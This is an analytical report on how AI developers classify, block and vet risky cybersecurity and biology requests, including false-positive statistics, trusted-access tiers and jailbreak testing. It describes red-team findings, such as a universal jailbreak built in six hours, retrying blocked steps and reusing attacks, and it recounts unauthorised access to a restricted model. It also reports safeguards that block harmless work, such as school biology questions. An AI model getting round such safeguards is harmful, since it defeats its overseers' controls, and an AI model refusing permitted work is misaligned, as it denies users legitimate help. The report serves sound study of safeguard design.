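The high-risk category is the hardest to handle because honest and criminal requests can be worded identically. They differ in who is asking and whether the network's owner agreed. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either, and a criminal can easily claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category for the public, including professionals who do this work.

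Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and it classed finding easier flaws as low-risk dual use. How a developer should treat a request therefore depends partly on what competitors have released, and the developer has to revise its rules as competitors' models improve. The rule is also awkward to apply, since nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find before looking for it. In September Anthropic simplified the rule with Fable 5.1, which lets everyone search source code for flaws.

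### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier in effect measures how suspicious a request looks, and the developer chooses the level at which to block. Anthropic sets that level low enough to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than at any earlier launch, and it includes much of the low-risk category and some benign work.

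The margin catches harmful requests that look nearly innocent. It also makes small jailbreaks less harmful, because if a user finds wording that gets slightly past the classifier, the extra answers are ones Anthropic would have been fairly happy to give anyway.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was suspended in June after Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the demonstration. It concluded that the technique had worked only on borderline requests.

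Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine programming. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the classifier barely hindered attackers, who could use one of those models instead, and it inconvenienced ordinary programmers. Its main benefit was probably to reassure the government. The export controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

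### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier will usually be wrong when it flags one. Imagine a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Harmful requests flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of flags that are right: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

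For half of its flags to be correct, this classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless requests. The numbers in this example are invented, but the same problem arises whenever harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

If a developer banned everyone who triggered the classifier once, about 99 of every 100 bans would be mistakes. Giving those people an answer from a slightly weaker model does much less damage, which is a good reason to use a fallback.

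The same classifier's flags are far more likely to be right when the developer already has reason to suspect the accounts involved. Suppose it checks 10,000 requests from a group of linked accounts, and 1,000 of the requests are harmful. It flags 990 harmful requests and 90 harmless ones, so about 92% of its flags are right. A reviewer deciding whether to close an account should therefore consider the account's history along with the flag.

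The developer can also move the threshold. The next table uses the same million requests, again with invented rates.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Middle: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
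| Strict: catches all, wrongly flags 5% | 100 | 0 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one catches nine more harmful requests and flags about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each harmful request caught. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches one more harmful request and flags about 40,000 more harmless ones. Flagging that many would be unreasonable to stop one request for a spam email, but it might be reasonable to stop one for help with a biological weapon. This is roughly why Anthropic accepted so many more false positives in biology.

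Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the classifier, for example by training it on better data.

A person whose request fails can reword it and try again, so a 99% catch rate is less safe than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the developer still needs to monitor accounts for repeated attempts.

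### How Anthropic has moved the line

Anthropic has adjusted the classifiers repeatedly since the launch, and apart from the July change it has mostly loosened them.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with very broad classifiers | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | More false positives in routine programming |
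| August 7 | Anthropic rewrites the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 launches | 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 launches | "Many" biology and cybersecurity requests still go to weaker models |

The launch figure includes fallbacks that were correct, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, not requests, and one session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a fallback, about 18% of sessions would have at least one. To keep the share of sessions below 5%, the chance per request would have to be about 0.25% or lower.

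An average over all sessions also doesn't show who is affected. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back to a weaker model, Anthropic could truthfully report a figure under 5% even though Fable 5 was useless for biology. This is close to what happened, since the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier rather than only changing its threshold. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how it first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates restricted subjects from permitted ones. It added detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and then produced new training examples from the rules. After the retraining, Fable 5 could answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and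 school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed restricted.

The 60% figure for Fable 5.1, which ITPro attributes to Anthropic in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, is harder to interpret. Anthropic says in the model's system card that it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, yet it also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the classifier improved. But the card defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", and Anthropic intends to block the requests in its margin, so on a strict reading, harmless requests there don't count as false positives. Some of the improvement may also come from letting everyone search source code for flaws, which turned many blocked requests into permitted ones. Anthropic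 acknowledges in the card that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

The 5%, 85% and 60% figures can't be combined into a current rate, partly because the total depends on how many fallbacks were about biology. If 5,000 of every 100,000 sessions had a fallback in June and 3,000 of those were about biology, an 85% cut would leave 2,450 fallbacks in total. If only 1,000 were about biology, it would leave 4,150. The cybersecurity figure can't be applied to the remaining fallbacks either, because it counts mistakes and the other two count all fallbacks.

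Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2, the newest version, describes the fallbacks but gives no percentage, so customers can't tell from it whether false positives have fallen since September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the arrangement is otherwise the same, with one underlying model and extra safeguards on the public version.

### Did more harmful requests get through?

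The biggest gap in these figures is that a fall in fallbacks says almost nothing about whether the classifier still catches the dangerous requests. In the example of a million requests, the classifier flagged 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose a new version cuts the harmless flags by 85%, to about 1,500:

- If it still catches 99 harmful requests, total flags fall by 84.2%.
- If it catches only 90, total flags fall by 84.3%.

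The second version misses ten harmful requests instead of one, but the reported improvement is almost the same because harmful requests are such a small part of the total traffic.

Anthropic checked its new biology classifier before making the change in August, and reports that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. This is reassuring but vague, since the announcement gives no rate for missed requests before or after the change. A developer can't count the requests it missed in live traffic, but it can run the old and new classifiers on the same set of known harmful requests and publish both miss rates next to the change in false positives. The set should include harmful requests disguised as ordinary work, since a classifier could easily do well on the obvious ones and still miss those.

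### The complaints

Some early false positives were comical. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model, though the question soon worked normally. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking had become a running joke by August, but also that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

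An outside test gives a better idea of the scale. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects, and ran the same questions through Opus 4.8 for comparison. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
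| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, which suggests it was reacting to biology in general rather than to danger. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The results are an undated snapshot by a pseudonymous tester, though the nearly complete block on biology is consistent with the classifier Anthropic used before August.

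Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample. Even if the true block rate in computer security were as high as 18%, about one in 20 sets of 15 questions would have no blocks. Exam questions test knowledge of concepts, which Anthropic puts in its benign category, so a security worker can't learn much from the result about a normal day's work.

Rob T. Lee, the head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5's classifiers sent his routine work to Opus 4.8 during early testing, including basic forensics and responding to break-ins. Anthropic's list, published later, names incident response as a benign use that the classifiers aren't meant to block. By that standard, at least some of these fallbacks were mistakes or resulted from the safety margin.

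In the exam test, which used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, a blocked question produced an error message, and no other model answered it. If one of several AI agents working together gets such an error, the whole job can stop. A research group that leaves agents running overnight might prefer a weaker model that finishes the work.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic admitted from the start that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate people. Its main defence is that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The dates support this, since the improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. During most of that time, programmers, lawyers and others with no interest in biology could use the model. A biologist whose request fell back to Opus 4.8 usually got about the same answer as if Fable 5 had not been released.

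The company also argues that biology is unusually hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the germ that causes the disease, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic believes that well-funded groups know how to disguise such work as ordinary research.

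This is a strong argument for restricting virology but a weak one for blocking a question about giraffes. Anthropic's better argument for blocking the giraffe question is that it hadn't yet built a classifier that could tell the two apart, and the August update supports this. The update helped professional biologists much less. Anthropic conceded at the time that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional research or drug development, because it still blocked the requests those scientists most need to make. No choice of threshold can fix this while the classifier has no information about who sent the request.

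## Wider access for vetted users

In a trusted-access programme, the developer checks who its customers are and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards for their accounts. These checks provide information about the customer that a classifier lacks.

### The same request from two people

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that even a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" is ambiguous, because the sender may want to repair the flaws or exploit them. The company's later *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to requests about a publicly known flaw at three levels of access. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 wouldn't write a demonstration attack. With verified access, it wrote one, which a security team might need to check that a repair works, but it refused to try the attack on a live website. Only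 GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, complied with that request. Nothing in the request proved that the website's owner had agreed, so OpenAI was relying on what it knew about the customer.

Some invented numbers show how much this can help. Suppose 1,000 people want help with penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points. Fifty of them are criminals. The developer's check accepts 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the criminals:

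- Honest people accepted: 950 × 0.9 = 855
- Criminals accepted: 50 × 0.1 = 5
- Share of accepted people who are criminals: 5 ÷ 860 ≈ 0.6%

The check reduces the share of criminals from one in 20 applicants to about one in 170 approved users. It also turns away 95 honest people, and the five criminals who pass, probably the best prepared of the 50, get a more useful tool than the public has.

### OpenAI began with many people

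OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated check would meet fewer refusals, while a limited set of organisations could use more permissive models by invitation. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest of several new tiers included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled software without its source code.

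OpenAI then made the scheme part of a larger initiative called Daybreak, which also includes tools for finding and repairing flaws. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI added two access tiers, now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for everyday defence, and Red is for work that involves attacking systems with permission.

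### Anthropic began with a few organisations

In April, Anthropic instead chose organisations by how much depended on their software, and gave them its strongest model, Mythos Preview. *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

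Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June. They came from more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

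Ten days later, the US order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 also interrupted access to the newer Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from access, including those employed by Anthropic, so the company switched the model off for everyone. A set of US organisations regained access first. In September, Anthropic was still offering the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to US organisations, so foreign partners had to wait longer for the newer models.

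Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which let approved customers use its less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. In October, Anthropic added Mythos models to the program and divided it into three tiers. Glasswing members are moving into the top tier.

### The cybersecurity programmes in late 2026

The two companies' programmes now look fairly similar. The table draws on OpenAI's guide to Daybreak from late November and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* from early December.

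| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on Astra or the GPT-6.2 models | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra and GPT-6.2, plus specialised models for penetration testing and building attacks | Stronger verification; a further approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber |
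| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether suspected flaws are real, including on Mythos 5.2 | Identity or business check, and login with more than a password |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and building attacks | Evidence of the team's work, background checks and organisation-controlled devices |
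| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | In-depth review with the US government |

OpenAI opened its programme to individuals much earlier, but Anthropic now offers independent researchers more access. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its strongest model, whereas Daybreak Blue gives researchers OpenAI's strongest models only with the standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue users reduced refusals on Astra.

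Under Anthropic's rules, a penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show a recent contract, report or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

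Some safeguards stay on for every vetted customer. In all tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request that states a malicious purpose. The last rule will not catch criminals who hide their purpose. OpenAI's safeguards still block theft of login details and malware deployment. Approval in one subject doesn't carry over to another, so a penetration tester with access to Mythos 5.2 still faces the normal restrictions on biology.

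Both companies also limit where customers can use their access. A security firm needs separate approval to build it into a service for clients. With Daybreak, reduced refusals are off by default, which keeps the more permissive model away from employees who don't need it.

Anthropic normally stores conversations in the programme and has people review automated safety alerts. Customers that already have a data retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Monitoring is harder in the programme than for ordinary accounts because a penetration tester's normal requests look like an attack. Reviewers need to know which systems the customer has permission to test, since the requests alone may not show whether the activity is authorised.

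Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation exceeds the user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit.

### The biology programmes

Vetting matters even more to biologists, because the public versions of Anthropic's strongest models still block most professional research. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, writing that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

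OpenAI gives vetted users wider access mainly through GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences. According to eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind*, access began with enterprise customers in the United States, and the rollout included Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers that existed by November. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research model for a limited set of organisations, but the company monitors Discovery users more strictly. University laboratories in the United States can apply through a separate academic plan. All access is for internal research only.

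According to OpenAI's *Request access*, the company looks in applicants for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, a person accountable for safety, and tight control over which employees can use the model. The person who applies must also show government identification.

A separate programme relaxes the biology safeguards on OpenAI's general models. Under its terms, set out in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks organisations to have a way to report misconduct and controls against misuse by their own staff. Customers must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if their misuse leads to a claim from someone else.

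Anthropic took longer to open its programme. In late summer, it reported enrolling the first participants in a life-sciences programme developed with the US government, while other biologists and chemists remained limited to Opus models. By late November, scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through this Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

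### What a check on identity can't establish

Checking a passport confirms who someone is, but not what they plan to do with a model. A qualified tester might take illegal work on the side, and an honest employee might start stealing after a dispute with the company. Requiring background checks and staff oversight reduces this risk, but much of the evidence that an organisation meets these requirements comes from the organisation itself, and a dishonest company can falsely promise that somebody approves every test.

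Technical requirements are easier to enforce. OpenAI makes individual Daybreak users sign in without a password and register a physical security key, so a stolen password is useless. Customers in Anthropic's lowest tier can use API keys, which work like passwords for software, only if the keys expire within seven days. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in that tier on December 15. These measures make it harder to steal or casually share an account, but they don't stop an approved user from running a request for a friend.

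Contractors are another weak point, because an organisation may vet its employees carefully and then give an outside company access to the same systems. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for access itself. A developer should hold its own suppliers to the same standard.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The best-known failure of restricted access in 2026 involved an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for the contractor, and that job helped the group get in. They were still using the model two weeks later.

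Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had no indication that the activity had spread further or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Discord group that got access reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. According to the headline of Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026), the group got the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency.

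This incident was less serious than the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, although reports often call it a leak. The group had access to a hosted model, which Anthropic could cut off, and nobody reported that they had a copy of the model. The two weeks of use are still worrying because systems that look for cyberattacks may not detect an intruder who never attempts one. The developer therefore also has to check that it approved everyone using the model.

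David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies and that a breach was bound to happen. If 40 companies each gave the model to 75 employees, and each employee independently had a 0.05% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of a breach would be about 4% at any one company but about 78% across all 40.

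Anthropic's later limit of 75 users for Red Team Access can therefore make a breach at any one customer unlikely, but in a programme with many customers, a breach at one of them is still likely. Lindner also inferred that China must already have had Mythos if a random online group did. The incident makes that more plausible but isn't evidence that it happened, since the group had an insider's help.

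### Who gets left out

Large companies are easier to vet than volunteers, so a developer that accepts the easy cases first will mostly help organisations that already have large security teams. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 organisations, including eight banks and investment companies.

The delay can also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with the model might find flaws and build products that its rivals can't match. Axios also notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from a dangerous ability while keeping it restricted. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name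 the 150 organisations it added in June, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the company favoured good customers.

Early members keep some of their advantage. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models, while every other organisation goes through a review with the US government. It also says eligibility can depend on the legal environment where an applicant operates and on whether someone could force the applicant to share its access. This is a reasonable security concern, but it means a hospital could be denied access because of its government's powers, regardless of its own conduct.

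*Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), from Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, asks who decides which users are "legitimate" and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. It reports calls for stronger government oversight. Such oversight could make companies more accountable, but the June order shows that a government can also exclude foreigners far more sweepingly than a company would. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is a smaller example of such exclusion, since a university laboratory in Lahore can't use it, no matter how good the laboratory's safety record is.

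Requirements that sound neutral can also exclude small groups. A pharmaceutical company probably already has someone responsible for preventing misuse by its staff. A laboratory with four researchers would have to give one of them the job, and that person might have to monitor their own supervisor.

### The developers' reply

OpenAI accepts that it shouldn't choose who gets to defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI's solution is to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate more of the decisions. But it also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is subjective and hard for an unknown researcher to demonstrate.

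Anthropic defends its narrow start mainly on safety grounds. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need advanced cyber tools, but that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Under those conditions, choosing partners whose software serves 100 million people is a sensible way to ration access. This approach becomes harder to justify as safeguards improve, and Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals.

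Both companies also offer some of their models' benefits to customers without direct access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that its business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, even if they couldn't send the model other requests. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how OpenAI puts its models into other companies' security products.

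This arrangement is probably the best option for a small hospital, which needs its systems repaired more than it needs a model that can attack them. A list of flaws could still help an attacker, so the developer has to control who receives the results. The arrangement is also of little use to an independent researcher with a new idea, because the product's maker has already decided what the model will do.

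### What a programme should publish

Applicants need to know the rules, and everyone else needs enough information to judge whether the developer follows them. A single acceptance rate isn't enough. Suppose a programme receives 900 applications from large companies and accepts 95% of them, then receives 100 from independent researchers and accepts 40%:

- Accepted: 855 + 40 = 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%

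The total looks generous even though the programme refused most independent researchers. The developer should break the figures down by type of applicant and region, combining very small groups so that nobody can identify individual applicants.

| What to publish | Why it matters | What the cybersecurity programmes publish |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and accepted evidence | Applicants can tell whether they have a chance | Anthropic gives detailed evidence for Red Team Access; OpenAI lists general factors |
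| Numbers accepted, refused and waiting | Outsiders can see who gets left out | Neither programme's guide gives them |
| Time to decision | A long wait can use up the defenders' lead | Anthropic aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but says the latter is taking longer |
| Withdrawals and unauthorised access | Outsiders can see how often vetting fails | Neither programme's guide gives figures |
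| Reasons for refusal and a way to appeal | Applicants can correct mistakes | Anthropic gives general reasons and allows a new application after seven days |

The developer should publish the median time to a decision and the time within which it decides 90% of cases. An average can look short because easy applications go through quickly, even when a few difficult ones wait for months.

A vetted-access programme needs separate procedures for people it refuses and for approved users whose work is still blocked. Anthropic (2026) told one approved customer in September to report suspected false positives through a form, and promised that a team would review the specific block. This procedure does not help people who are still trying to join the programme.

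Anthropic's seven-day rule works well for an applicant who forgot a document or applied from the wrong account, but it doesn't help someone the company refused because of their country or customers, since a second application would contain the same facts. That person needs a specific reason for the refusal and, like a suspended customer, an independent appeal. If the developer also publishes how many refusals its reviewers overturn, applicants can judge whether an appeal is worth making.

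## Testing a restriction and rating its failures

Vetting customers for wider access makes sense only if everyone else can't get the same help by jailbreaking the public model. Developers often assure the public that they can't, on the grounds that some people tried to break the safeguards and failed. The value of that assurance depends on who tried, for how long, what access they had, which harms they tested for, and what they found.

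### Six hours against thousands of hours

AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, AISI found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. The attack took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem in the version it was given.

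Fable 5 appeared to do far better in June. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours testing it and a related model, Mythos 5, without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). The company told ITPro that its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, had also produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. In its system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

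The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that Fable 5 was hundreds of times harder to break. Six hours is how long one successful attack took to develop, while the thousands of hours are a total for many people who didn't succeed. If 200 people each spend ten hours on a model, the total is 2,000 hours, but none of them would find an attack that takes a specialist two weeks.

Test results also depend on how much the developer shows its testers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. With this help, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Real attackers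 don't have this information, so they would probably need longer. Giving testers more information is the better way to find weaknesses, but a developer that tells them less may get a more flattering result.

The safeguards also differed in what they blocked. Fable 5's classifiers blocked most hacking-related work, including legitimate penetration testing, along with many harmless related requests. GPT-5.5 left more of this work open to the public. A safeguard that blocks more leaves an attacker fewer ways around it, but it also blocks more requests from honest users.

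Developers define universal jailbreaks differently. In OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-5.6, an attack counted as universal only if it produced forbidden output on multiple examples. Anthropic reserves the term for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. An attack that worked on five tasks out of 20 might be universal by OpenAI's definition but narrow by Anthropic's.

Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 could be true even if narrower jailbreaks worked. 0DIN, which sells a security scanner for AI systems, says that 11 jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on the model on its first day. A hacker also claimed to have jailbroken it shortly after launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said this wasn't a real jailbreak.

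Comparisons are more informative when the same testers repeat a similar test. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that by December 2025 AISI had broken every leading model it tested, but the time needed to break some developers' models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. Expert time is a useful rough measure of the effort an attack takes, but it also depends on the experts. OpenAI notes that its outside testers build up knowledge from one launch to the next, so a model that takes them as long to break as the last one did may have better safeguards.

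### Does the jailbroken model still work?

A jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write working code isn't much use to an attacker. Testers therefore need to check the quality of the answers as well as whether the model refuses.

OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 after spending more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, the test of finding known flaws. The model normally solved 83.6% of the tasks. With the jailbreak and no safeguards, it solved 83.0%, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI made changes. That last figure covers only one attack, and AISI's results show that there were others.

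OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Suppose an attack needs 50 steps and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards:

- Chance that all 50 get through: 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

This is a fair argument if one block ends the attack. If the attacker can retry the blocked step, the safeguards only slow the attack, unless the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

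The timing of a block also matters. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (over 99%), but only after an average of 27 turns. Those early turns were probably of little use, since Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests without its fallback. They might be more useful on a different task, and a developer that reported only the 99% would miss this.

Catch rates from different companies are even harder to compare, because each company writes its own test. In a test that OpenAI made deliberately hard, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity examples and 94.8% of the biology ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers did so well on Anthropic's set of harmful examples that Anthropic calls the test fully saturated, which means it can't reveal the failures that remain.

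### What no successes in 1,000 attempts can prove

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard and every one fails. The true success rate may be zero, or it may be so low that the testers happened not to see a success. Statisticians can work out how high the rate could plausibly be:

- If 1% of attempts succeed, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%.
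- If 0.3% succeed, the chance is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%.

A rate of 1% is therefore almost impossible to reconcile with the result, while 0.3% is barely plausible. By convention, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, because if it were 0.3% or higher, a test like theirs would end without a single success at most 5% of the time. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, a shortcut called the rule of three.

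A limit of 0.3% would still allow up to 3,000 successes in a million attempts, and a popular model receives many requests.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The rule only works if the attempts are independent, and in real tests they rarely are. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and didn't get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Dividing three by 6,500 gives a limit of about 0.05%, but the testers probably sent many requests as part of the same attempt. If each attempt took 20 requests, there were only 325 attempts, and the limit rises to about 0.9%. The formula can't use the 1,000 hours of Anthropic's bug bounty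 because it requires the number of attempts, not hours.

The larger problem is that attackers learn. A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations. Someone who guesses at random has a 0.1% chance each time, however many guesses they have already made. Someone who rules out each failed guess will open the lock within 1,000 tries, and someone who can feel when a single digit is right needs at most 30. The lock is the same in all three cases, but testing it with the first person would be almost no help in predicting how it would hold up against the third.

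A jailbreak can also be reused. If AISI had stopped work on GPT-5.5 after five hours, it might have reported no universal jailbreak, and the rule of three would have given a reassuringly low upper bound on the failure rate. An hour later, it had an attack that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The attacker's success rate rose from roughly zero to roughly 100%, although the model had not changed.

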